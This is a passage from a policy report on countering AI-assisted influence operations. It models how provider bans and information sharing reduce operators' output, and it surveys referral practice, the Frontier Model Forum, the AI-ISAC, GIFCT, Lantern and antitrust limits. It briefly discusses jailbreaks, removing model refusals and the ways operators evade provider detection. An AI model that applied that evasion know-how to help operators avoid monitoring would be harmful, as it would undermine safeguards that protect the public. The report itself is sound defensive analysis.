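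Olejnik did not test whether the replies persuaded anyone. The judge, Qwen3-30B, was also one of the open-weight models being tested, so it scored its own output as well as the other models'. When replying directly to a post, every model missed the requested length by more than 20 per cent at least three-quarters of the time.

None of these experiments compares a current open-weight model with a current closed one, but general benchmarks give a rough idea of the gap. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on its index of general capability. Its October 2025 estimate of the average lag was three months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months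 on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. Epoch AI's two estimates don't show the average gap shrinking, although *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes open-weight models as rapidly closing the gap and apparently level or ahead in some domains.

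A lag of a few months matters very little for tweets, since much older models could already write them. It probably matters more for software such as the platform that ran a thousand fake accounts in Malaysia. Removing a model's refusals can cause further problems, as CopyCop's badly formatted articles showed. But for a task a closed model refuses, an open-weight model may be the better tool even if it is less capable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could make it do through fine-tuning, and a closed model with its provider's safeguards in place.

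### What AI adds to an operation

The best measurement from a real operation concerns DCWeekly, a Russian-run website that posed as an American news outlet. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. It then began using AI to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. One article published that day still contained a notice that GPT-3 had generated it. Other leaked text showed that the operators also used AI to score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to publish.

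After the site adopted AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues compared this output with the busier part of the earlier period, because the site had slowed down in the two months before adoption and including them would have exaggerated the increase. The site also drew on a wider range of sources. A statistical measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, although it averages how many topics each article mixes rather than how many the whole site covers.

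To find out whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore allowed the operation to publish more without making each article more persuasive.

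If DCWeekly would have kept publishing at its old rate without AI, its output would have been about 42 per cent of what it was with AI. That figure is only a rough guide to other operations. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that the operation changed in other ways at the same time. Wack also warned that the results don't apply to campaigns in other contexts, as Dolan reported in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (2025).

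DCWeekly is an unusual baseline because its old method, copying articles, also took very little work. The site averaged roughly 650 articles a week over the eight months, most of them before it used AI. By comparison, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak during the 2016 US election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The agency had to invent personas and write original posts, and a model would save the most work on those tasks.

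AI also made DCWeekly's articles harder to trace, a benefit that article counts don't measure. Anyone could trace the copied articles by searching for a sentence from them, but the same search found nothing for the rewritten ones. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) had warned that operations might become harder to discover if a model wrote new text every time.

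More articles do not guarantee more readers, however. In the Rybar-linked batch of tweets, from an operation that OpenAI named "Fish Food", the most-viewed tweet had at least 2,600 times as many views as the least-viewed one, and it came from an account with more than 700 times as many followers. A different model might have written slightly better or worse tweets, but that could hardly have changed their views by as much.

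### What coordination can take away

Coordination could make closed models harder to use in two ways. A warning from another company makes a provider more likely to catch an operator. If several providers ban the operator at once, being caught also costs more, because the operator has several accounts to replace. Musser did not model coordination, but the cost model does include both the chance of detection and its price. An operator who can choose between a monitored closed model and an open-weight one will prefer the closed model as long as

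**P × λ < c × (p₁ − p₂) / p₂**

Here λ is the chance of detection per output, P is what each detection costs the operator, and c is the cost of checking one draft, about 10 cents at Musser's average values. The share of drafts that are usable is p₁ for the closed model and p₂ for the open-weight model. Operators tolerate bans only while the closed model's better drafts save them more than the bans cost.

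If three-quarters of the closed model's drafts are usable and the operator's only alternative is writing by hand, Musser estimates that the provider would need at least a 4 per cent chance of detecting misuse per output to make the operator give up the model. Monitoring could then cancel the entire saving from using the model, about $3 million over 10 million posts. But if an open-weight model is 90 per cent as good, the operator switches to it once the chance of detection reaches about 0.2 per cent, and monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of the campaign. Better detection beyond that point adds no further cost, because the operator has already switched.

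Musser's figures date from 2023, and the gap between open and closed models has probably narrowed for short posts since then. If both kinds of model produce usable posts nearly every time, p₁ and p₂ are almost equal and the formula gives a value close to zero. Coordination among closed providers would then add almost nothing to the cost of writing posts, but it could still raise the cost of building software or doing other work that open-weight models do noticeably worse.

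Small operations may also be easier to discourage than large ones. In one of Musser's scenarios, an operator must spend $600 fine-tuning an open-weight model to match the closed one. If the closed provider has a 0.1 per cent chance of catching each output, that expense pays off only after about 130,000 outputs. The Kenyan operator who ordered tweets in batches of 50 would have needed 2,600 batches to reach that number. But operators can now download already fine-tuned models, so the main obstacle for a small operation may be setting one up.

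### A worked example

The premises fit together in a simple formula. Let an operation's output be 1 with the best model, s with a substitute and b without AI. A share d of blocked operators switch to the substitute, and the others carry on without AI. Blocking then reduces average output by

**1 − [d × s + (1 − d) × b]**

Suppose, for illustration, that an operation produces half as much without AI (b = 0.5), a substitute is 90 per cent as good as the best model (s = 0.9), and 80 per cent of blocked operators switch to it (d = 0.8). Average output after blocking is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, a cut of 18 per cent.

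| Scenario | s | d | Output left | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider blocks operators on its own | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 18% |
| Closed providers act together, and only a weaker open-weight model remains | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 26% |
| Most operators lose the open-weight model too | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.59 | 41% |
| No operator finds a substitute | n/a | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |

The cut can't exceed 50 per cent here, because operators can still produce half as much without any AI. The formula is equivalent to (1 − b) − d × (s − b), where the first term is this ceiling and the second is the output that operators recover by switching. When one provider acts alone, they recover 32 of the 50 points. Cooperation among closed providers reduces that by 8 points, and keeping most operators away from the open-weight model reduces it by another 15. Most of the possible gain from coordination in this example therefore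 depends on models that closed providers don't control.

The persuasion experiments suggest that these values for s are reasonable for conversations. The closed models that Chen and colleagues tested had 81 to 95 per cent of the best model's effect. The specially tuned Llama model had about 77 per cent of the effect of the best closed model in the same paper, although the two figures come from different experiments. For single posts, s is probably close to 1 even with an open-weight model. Using DCWeekly's figure of 0.42 for b changes the first three cuts only slightly, to 20, 28 and 47 per cent. The value of d is mostly guesswork.

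The example also assumes that every ban works. If half of the banned operators return with new accounts and carry on as before, all of these cuts are halved. A provider acting alone would then reduce output by only 9 per cent. For some providers, making it harder to open a new account could achieve more than an agreement with their competitors.

### Why output is not influence

An 18 per cent cut in output could reduce an operation's influence by much more or much less than 18 per cent. Influence depends on how many people see the material, how much attention they pay to it and whether it changes what they think or do. An operator who has to produce less will probably drop the least useful work first. Dropping the least-viewed of the six "Fish Food" tweets would have cut that output by a sixth but lost the operation only 57 views.

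"Trolling Stone", another operation that OpenAI reported in February 2026, had the same mismatch. It defended Rudnev, an alleged cult leader, in a legal case in Argentina. The operators' instructions required every fake account to post 20 times a day, but typical Facebook posts received fewer than ten likes, comments or other reactions. OpenAI still placed the operation at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale, because regional Argentine news outlets appeared to have published some of its articles. A warning to a few editors might have prevented this, while halving the number of Facebook posts would have made little difference.

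The persuasion experiments can't fill this gap. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Someone scrolling past a tweet gives it far less attention. A model that moves opinion by 10 points in an experiment may have almost no effect through an account that nobody follows.

Volume does matter for operations that try to flood a discussion so that people can't find anything else, since they don't need to convince anyone. Repetition can also make a claim seem truer (the illusory truth effect). *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the possibility that operators could use AI to exploit this effect by rewording one message for many accounts. For operations like these, a cut in output is a better guide to lost influence, provided that people were seeing the posts.

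### One good model outside the scheme

The most serious objection to coordination is that a single adequate model outside the scheme undoes most of the gain. In the worked example, if the remaining open-weight model is as good as the closed substitutes (s = 0.9), closed providers acting together achieve an 18 per cent cut, the same as one of them achieves alone. Olejnik argues more broadly that small models able to run a political persona are already public, so tighter control of the most advanced models won't remove them. Olejnik would instead put the effort into detecting coordinated behaviour on social media and disrupting the account farms and proxy networks that operations depend on.

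This argument is hard to answer for writing posts, but it is weaker for operations as a whole, because operators also use closed models for planning, software and reports, and some return to them despite having alternatives. Many operators risk relying on another company's servers, as the number caught on ChatGPT and Claude shows, although Olejnik reasons that covert operations can't do so safely. Coordination can still delay these operators, raise their costs and expose them, even if it can't keep them away from AI for good.

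Delaying operators could matter more than permanently reducing their output. A2Z's social media accounts fell silent for about twelve weeks in 2024. If the ban caused the silence and the operators then returned at 90 per cent of their former output, they would have produced 31 per cent less over a year, compared with 10 per cent less if they had switched models immediately. The silence also covered three election periods, when the posts might have mattered most. It could have lasted longer if other providers had been watching for the same people.

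Cost is a weaker reply, at least for text. Musser's $250,000 over 10 million posts comes to 2.5 cents a post, so a campaign of 100,000 posts would cost an extra $2,500. A "Fish Food" user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal with an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000, and $2,500 would matter little to an operation with that much money. Losing a closed model in the middle of a software project could cost the operation considerably more, but nobody has published an estimate.

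Exposing an operation's websites and social media accounts probably offers the largest gain. Even operators who run their own model need these, and a provider may have identified them before banning the operators. If the provider shares what it found, investigators at other companies can look for the same accounts. In the "No Bell" case, which OpenAI investigated after a lead from Meta, Meta removed Facebook Pages that had posted the ChatGPT user's work. The effects of exposure don't last forever either. After the BBC revealed in December 2023 that DCWeekly was part of a Russian operation, very similar websites appeared within months.

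Blocking operators can make their activity harder to expose. An operator who moves to a private machine no longer leaves prompts or status reports for a provider to find, so every ban risks ending a useful source of information. Providers can reduce this loss by recording and sharing what they know before they close accounts.

### What a coalition should measure

The number of banned accounts is easy to publish but is weak evidence of whether coordination works. The Bangladeshi operator alone could add 29 to the total. If replacing an account takes an hour, a determined operator can easily generate dozens of bans. If the provider then makes new accounts harder to open, the same operator may give up after two bans, and the total falls even though the safeguards have improved. The total also rises when misuse grows or detection improves, and nobody can tell from the total which has happened.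 In a coalition, five companies that ban the same operator could also report five successes.

The time until an operator reappears is more informative. Members could record how many operators return within 30, 90 and 180 days of a ban, whether to the same provider, another provider or social media. Social media matters because new posts can reveal operators who now use a private model, as they revealed A2Z's return. If no one finds an operator again, the coalition should record only that, because the operator may have stopped or become better at hiding.

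Members should also measure recurrence across providers, meaning the share of operators banned by one member that another member later finds on its own service. This share rises both when more operators switch providers and when companies get better at recognising them. Reporting how many cases each company checked and keeping the matching method the same from one period to the next would help members interpret changes. The coalition could also compare recurrence among operators whose details a company shared immediately with recurrence among those whose details it shared late. That comparison could be skewed, because companies probably share the most serious cases first, and those operators may be the most determined to return.

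Investigators could measure the cost of starting again by estimating the staff time, phone numbers, subscriptions and replacement accounts an operator needs. Musser's $6.84 was an assumption about labour alone, and a few well-documented cases would give a better figure. The coalition could also measure the quality of substitutes by giving closed models and fine-tuned open-weight models the same tasks. These should include writing software and planning as well as writing posts, because a closed model's advantage is likely to vary by task.

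Finally, the coalition needs to know whether fewer people see an operation's material after a ban. Model providers can't measure this themselves, so social media companies would have to supply view counts from before and after the ban, ideally excluding views from the operation's own fake accounts. An operation that returns within a week but loses an account with 600,000 followers may be set back more than one that stays away for three months and keeps its audience.

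## How providers share information about an operator

A coalition could make these measurements only if its members told one another about the operators they catch. They do this through referrals, in which one provider reports a suspected actor to another, which then investigates. Referrals don't yet account for many discoveries. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its 2026 report through its own detection and investigations. Outside tips led to the other two, and only one tip came from a competing AI company.

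### A referral from start to finish

That tip concerned Kenya. OpenAI had noticed an actor returning to its service after earlier misuse and told Anthropic, which investigated, found the account behind the batches of 50 tweets, and removed it. Neither company has published the tip itself, so only part of the exchange is public. In a complete referral, the sender detects the activity, confirms it, decides what to send, states its confidence and transmits the information. The recipient then investigates, acts and reports back.

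Detection can start with a known actor, as it did in Kenya, or with unusual activity outside the model. On 11 September 2025, websites run by LKM, the French advertising agency behind some 70 fake news sites, published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which independent newsrooms would be unlikely to do by chance.

The sender then needs to confirm the suspicion, preferably with a different kind of evidence. The Kenyan user's batches of 50 were weak evidence by themselves, since the same user also used the same template to advertise retail brands. The political work was an influence operation because fake accounts presented it as grassroots opinion, and an investigator has to look at X to see that. In the Iranian cases, the users hid their location with VPNs but named their institutions in conversation, and Anthropic checked these statements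 against public sources.

A provider should send enough information for the recipient to find the actor, and should label each item. LKM's sites all ran from one shared deployment, so Anthropic published the deployment's identifier and a sample of the sites, and offered the full list separately. Labels matter because investigators collect many things that don't belong to the operator. In a surveillance case involving S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean vendor, Anthropic listed the hashtags that the vendor's software tracked and warned that they were not indicators of the actor. A recipient who missed that warning could have investigated the people under surveillance.

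A referral usually makes several claims, so a single statement of confidence is rarely enough. The sender may be sure that an account broke its rules, fairly sure that the same person was banned before, and unsure who is paying. Anthropic still does not know who was behind the Kenyan account, but considers alignment with the ruling coalition plausible based on the tweets' tone and hashtags. It removed the account anyway, because a ban depends on what the user did. But if a referral had presented the guess as a finding, another company might have repeated it as fact.

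A warning about an operator can easily reach nobody who will act on it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, cautions in its May 2026 brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that vague arrangements can overwhelm participants with low-value information and also leave important information unsent, because no one has the job of receiving it. Each provider therefore needs a named contact, and each referral needs conditions on who else may see it and when the recipient should delete it.

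The recipient should treat the referral as a lead and investigate for itself. A phone number may have passed to a new owner, and thousands of unrelated people may share a VPN address. Even if both companies have identified the right person, that person may have used the second service only for ordinary work. In the Kenya case, the recipient's investigation found a separate operation, which included stories that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 election.

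The obvious response is to remove the account, and Anthropic also built detection based on the Kenyan operation's pattern of behaviour. Two companies that both host an operator may need to agree on when to ban it. If one bans the operator on Monday and the other waits until Friday, the operator has four days to copy files out of the second account and register a third. A short delay before the bans can also give both companies time to record what they can see before the operator knows about the investigation.

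The last step, reporting back, is easy to skip because the recipient has already dealt with its own problem. Anthropic may have reported back to OpenAI about Kenya, but its published account ends with the ban and the new detection. In a useful reply, the recipient would say whether it found a match, when the actor first used its service, whether the actor broke its rules and what new indicators it found. The public record of A2Z lacks the date of first use. Replies that report no match are also useful, because a sender that hears only about matches can't tell how often its referrals waste recipients' time.

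### What outside investigators can add

The other tip came from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The tip led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who ran the daily output of Radio Lengo Songo. Much of the material looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. All Eyes on Wagner had reported that the Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017, and it independently confirmed the identities of people in the network.

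The tip in the Kenya case came from a company that could observe an account but perhaps not the person using it. In the Central African Republic case, people who knew the organisation and the individuals provided the tip, though they had no access to Claude's logs. Their knowledge helped Anthropic connect the user to Politology, which would have been much harder to do from prompts for radio scripts. Politology is a Wagner influence branch that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023.

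The Central African operation also had more impact. Anthropic rated it Category Four on the Breakout Scale because the station broadcast its content every day and local news outlets carried it, while the Kenyan tweets were rated Category One. Two cases are too few to compare the value of different kinds of tip, but they suggest that a coalition should take referrals from journalists and researchers as well as from its members. For privacy reasons, a provider can't give outsiders users' data in return, but it can tell them whether their lead was useful.

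### What to put in a referral

Providers can share five broad kinds of information, which differ in how much they help, how long they stay useful and how easily they can harm innocent people.

| Type of information | Usefulness | Shelf life | Risk to innocent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators, such as domains and social media accounts | High for social media platforms; high for a model provider if the operator mentions them in prompts | Until the operator replaces them | Low for a domain the operation owns; higher for hashtags and shared IP addresses |
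| Account identifiers, such as email addresses, phone numbers and payment details | Very high if the operator reuses them, otherwise none | Often short, since new ones are cheap | Moderate, because details can be stolen or pass to a new owner |
| Behavioural signatures | High against operators who rotate accounts | As long as the operator keeps the same working method | High if a provider acts on them alone |
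| Prompts | Very high for understanding an operation and proving intent | Long as evidence, shorter for detection | High, because they can contain other people's data |
| General trends | Low for finding one operator, useful for designing safeguards | Long | Very low |

The Bangladeshi fake-news operation shows how an identifier differs from a signature. The operator used 29 accounts, so a list of the first ten email addresses would soon have been useless, but the operator's program requested the same fixed batches whichever account it used. Anthropic has built its detection around such patterns.

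Some signatures are easy to change, however. The Bangladeshi operator could change its batch size tomorrow. The best signatures involve something the operator would find hard to give up. The operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates loaded the same "doctrine file" into hundreds of sessions, and the network aligned with the MEK kept lists of banned words and approved sources in its AI agents' memory. Operators who rely on such files would have to rewrite them, and perhaps retrain staff, to look different.

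Prompts are especially useful to share because they often reveal what the operator wants, but they can also contain a lot of victims' data. The MEK-aligned network analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. If Anthropic passed those prompts to five other companies, each would hold information that could put those people in danger. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a joint government and industry threat centre where companies could share high-risk prompts and patterns of suspicious behaviour, but not user logs that identify people. A provider could protect victims further by sending only the operator's own instructions, with names and pasted material removed, which should be enough for most referrals.

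### How many false alarms to expect

Behavioural signatures can flag more innocent accounts than hostile ones when a provider runs them across its whole user base, because hostile users are so rare. Suppose a provider has 50 million accounts, of which 500 belong to influence operations. It receives a signature that catches 80 per cent of hostile accounts and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 innocent ones. The signature would flag 400 hostile accounts and about 5,000 innocent ones, so more than nine in ten of the flagged accounts would be innocent.

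The provider can reduce false flags by requiring a second sign, such as a link to a known fake website. Suppose the second sign also appears on 80 per cent of hostile accounts and 1 in 100 innocent ones. If it is independent of the first, 320 of the 400 true flags remain, but only about 50 of the 5,000 false ones.

| Method | Hostile accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
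|---|---|---|---|
| Signature alone | 400 | about 5,000 | 7% |
| Signature and an independent second sign | 320 | about 50 | 86% |
| Signature and a second sign that 1 in 5 of the wrongly flagged users also show | 320 | about 1,000 | 24% |

When the provider requires both signs, it misses 180 of the 500 hostile accounts instead of 100, but it has far fewer flags to review. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per account, checking every flag takes about 93 hours with both signs, compared with 1,350 hours with the signature alone.

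Requiring a second sign works only if that sign is independent of the first, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose the signature is a request for 50 short posts and the second sign is an instruction to make them sound natural. Many marketers ask for both. If a fifth of the wrongly flagged users also show the second sign, about 1,000 innocent accounts remain flagged. A web domain or a link to a banned account is a better second sign, because a marketer has no ordinary reason to share either with an influence operation.

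A specific referral can also reduce the number of accounts a provider has to search. Suppose a tip includes a fake website's domain, 2,000 accounts have mentioned it, and five of those are hostile. The same signature would then catch four of the five and wrongly flag an account in only about one search in five. Providers therefore have a strong reason to send indicators and signatures together.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If providers treat one another's bans as proof, a user whom one company wrongly flags could lose access to every major model. A second provider that flags the user with the first provider's signature has only repeated the same test, but the companies may wrongly believe they have corroborated the case. When an appeal succeeds at one company, that company should send a correction to everyone who received the referral.

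### Public reports and private tips

Providers share most of their intelligence about influence operations through public reports and direct tips. Anyone can read a public report, including hosts, small developers and researchers who belong to no industry group. OpenAI used one to trace A2Z to Claude. But public reports can be slow to appear. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so some cases were up to nine months old when it was published. Operators can read the reports too, which is a reason to leave out the signatures that best identify them.

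A direct tip can arrive the same day and contain details that would be unsafe to publish. But investigators have to know whom to contact at the other company, and a developer without a threat-intelligence team probably sends and receives few tips. Direct tips also leave little public trace, so outsiders can't tell how often companies exchange them or how many produce no findings. The Kenyan tip is known only because Anthropic chose to credit OpenAI.

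### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has the most developed machinery for private sharing among AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. It covers three categories:

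- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them, with information about possible threat actors as one example
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as helping to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks

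The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, states that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. The report gives no count of items shared, accounts found or mistakes made, so outsiders must rely on the Forum's own judgement that the scheme works.

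Neither the three categories nor their examples include influence operations. The agreement is meant for major risks to national security and public safety, and the Forum calls its scope "deliberately narrow". The Forum came closest to the subject before the agreement, when it helped notify researchers at other member companies about lessons from OpenAI's threat-intelligence reports, which cover influence operations along with other misuse.

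Going by the published descriptions, the agreement does not cover influence operations as such, though parts of a case could qualify. If an operator used a new jailbreak, members could share it as a vulnerability, whatever the operator used it for. A lawyer might also argue that the Iranian users' VPNs and foreign phone numbers amounted to unauthorised access, which would make them a threat. But an operator in Nairobi who opens an ordinary account and asks for 50 tweets does not fit comfortably into any of the categories.

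The subject matter of influence-operation referrals seems to be the only real obstacle to sharing them through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum also limits what recipients may do with shared information, but its nine permitted uses include building profiles of threat actors and detecting misuse, which are the uses that recipients of such a referral would need.

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were also sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone trains a rival model on a provider's outputs in breach of its terms. Detecting this is much like investigating influence operations, because a company has to recognise customers whose individual requests may look harmless but whose overall pattern breaks the rules. However, the companies had a strong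 commercial reason to cooperate on copying, and they have no comparable reason to cooperate on influence operations such as fake Kenyan tweets.

The Forum would probably object to adding influence operations to the existing agreement. It argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams that work on a particular risk and keeps them participating. A biosecurity team, for example, has little use for a list of fake newsrooms. This is a fair argument for giving influence operations a separate list of contacts. That list could still use the Forum's legal and technical arrangements, which the Forum designed to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

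Membership in the Frontier Model Forum is a harder limit on sharing. The Forum requires applicants to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which rules out many hosts and small developers. No Chinese developer is a member, although several of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese. Two members, Amazon and Microsoft, run open-weight models for their cloud customers, so the Forum's reach extends a little beyond its members' own models.

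### The planned US centre

The US government has been planning another channel since July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Companies in sectors such as water, finance and health care already use similar centres to exchange security information. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that the AI-ISAC would be the first devoted to a technology instead of a sector.

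At that point the centre existed only as a draft memo. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had no launch date and did not want to duplicate what companies were already doing, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have opened it. IACI's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced a separate, private organisation with the same name.

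The government has meanwhile set up other bodies. In July 2026 it presented Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury that collects reports of software vulnerabilities found with AI and helps decide which to patch first (CyberScoop, *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that developers of open-source models are taking part, although the official who announced this did not name them. The Forum has no equivalent way to bring in open-weight developers that aren't members.

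In October, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's work with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). A month later, CISA, which had been working on the AI-ISAC, was still missing from public discussions of the task force, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026). *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the task force discussed on 12 November how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

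All of this concerns attacks on computers and infrastructure. Even if the AI-ISAC opens, its remit would have to grow considerably before someone designing a channel for sharing information about influence operations could rely on it.

Some people doubt that a new centre is needed. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, points out in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that AI is one tool among many and that nobody has created a separate centre for phishing. Meserole (2026) likewise told Congress, in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, that building on trusted channels would be faster than starting new ones. Meserole directs the Forum, so both arguments come from organisations that run existing channels. They may still be right, but the existing channels would first have to start covering influence operations.

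### Lessons from terrorism and child safety

Technology companies have shared information about harmful users and content for years. Two schemes are especially relevant, and they work in different ways.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, maintains a database of hashes, which are short codes computed from files. When one member finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to the database, and other members can check uploads against that hash without exchanging the video itself. Each member decides what to do about a match. By the early 2020s the database covered several hundred thousand distinct images and videos.

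This works because supporters of terrorist groups post the same material repeatedly. GIFCT's members can use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone crops or compresses a picture, but newly generated text has no original to match. With an ordinary hash, changing one comma produces a completely different code. "Fuzzy" hashes can recognise a lightly edited document, but a model can express the same claim in many ways with little shared wording. DCWeekly's rewritten articles were hard to trace for the same reason.

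Hashes could still help identify material that operators reuse, such as profile pictures, logos, forged letterheads and, on the provider's side, the operators' own instructions. The Kenyan template and the Emirati doctrine file stayed the same while the text generated from them changed. A provider could compute fuzzy hashes of such files and let others check for matches without sending the files. An operator could avoid a match on the instructions just by paraphrasing them, but many don't seem to do so.

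Lantern, a child-safety programme that the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, is a closer model for referrals. Its members share "signals", such as email addresses, usernames and web links, about accounts and behaviour that break their rules on child sexual exploitation. A signal is not proof of abuse, so the receiving company has to investigate under its own policies before it acts, as Anthropic did in Kenya.

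During Lantern's pilot, the file-storage company MEGA shared links that it had removed, and Meta investigated them and removed more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts. The Tech Coalition reported that 26 companies were taking part by the end of 2024. They uploaded about 296,000 new signals that year, bringing the total to more than a million, and acted against about 102,000 accounts. These totals show that companies can share leads on a large scale, but they don't show how many leads were wrong, which is what anyone running a similar scheme against influence operations would most need to know.

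Influence operations are also harder to cooperate on than child sexual abuse material, which is illegal almost everywhere and which a trained reviewer can usually recognise. A tweet that praises a Kenyan minister is legal, and the violation lies in who wrote it and how they hid that. Companies are more likely to disagree about such cases, and a mistake may silence a real political supporter. A scheme for sharing information about influence operations could borrow Lantern's rule that every recipient investigates for itself, but it should probably share far fewer leads, with more evidence for each.

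### When the model runs on a private machine

Sharing information cannot stop an operator from running an open-weight model on their own hardware, but it can expose the domains and social media accounts that the operation uses to reach people. In these cases, the most useful recipients are social media platforms, web hosts and the registrars that sold the domains.

Much of the evidence against LKM's network would have existed even if a local model had written every article. The agency registered its domains from France within ten weeks and ran all the sites on shared infrastructure. Most of the fake accounts on X were created in June and July 2025, and the sites published matching stories within minutes of each other. Investigators without access to the Claude account could have linked the sites from this evidence, though they might not have been able to name the agency.

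Speed matters more here because domains are easy to replace. CopyCop, which almost certainly runs its own models, averaged more than one new site a day in the first part of 2025. A list of its domains would be incomplete within days, so a monthly bulletin would mostly help researchers document past activity. Traits that carry over from site to site, such as page templates and hosting arrangements, stay useful for longer and may let a platform recognise a new site before anyone reports it.

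Closed providers should receive these indicators too, even when an operation appears to have stopped using their models. An operator who writes articles locally may still want a better model to repair the publishing software or draft a budget, and that code or document may well contain one of the domains. A provider with the list can find that account, which it would probably miss if it had closed the case because the articles now come from somewhere else.

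## Legal limits on sharing between competitors

When a provider makes a referral, it tells a competitor about one of its own customers. The provider's lawyer must first check whether the exchange could break antitrust law, whether the customer could sue, and whether privacy law allows the provider to share the details. Most US guidance on sharing threat information was written to address hacking, so it often fits influence operations badly.

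### Exchanging data and agreeing on a ban

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. Courts normally apply this test to exchanges of information. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Withdraws “Safety Zones” for Information Sharing and Other Collaborations* cites Supreme Court decisions from 1925 and 1975 in which even exchanging price information was not automatically illegal.

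An agreement to exclude a customer is riskier because it takes away the customer's alternatives. A marketing agency wrongly banned by one provider can go to another, but if five providers have agreed to refuse it, its lawyer can call the agreement a group boycott. Courts have sometimes condemned boycotts without examining their effects, especially when the companies involved controlled something their target needed to compete. Providers could more easily defend a joint ban on a real influence operation, since the ban doesn't protect them from a rival. But they might be wrong about the customer, and they would have to pay legal fees even if their defence was good.

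An agreement to withhold a product affects every customer. If several providers agreed not to sell a tool for managing large numbers of social media accounts, misuse might fall, but ordinary advertisers would lose a product that the companies would otherwise have competed to offer. Safety is a weak defense for such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a broadly similar claim against AI companies, alleging that the four coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers.

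Providers can avoid most of this risk by sharing evidence and letting each recipient decide what to do. A rule like Lantern's, that every recipient investigates for itself, would help show that nobody agreed on a boycott. Coordinating the timing of bans takes more care. A provider can tell the recipient when it plans to close an account on its own platform, but it is safer not to ask for a promise in return.

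### The 2014 statement on sharing threat data

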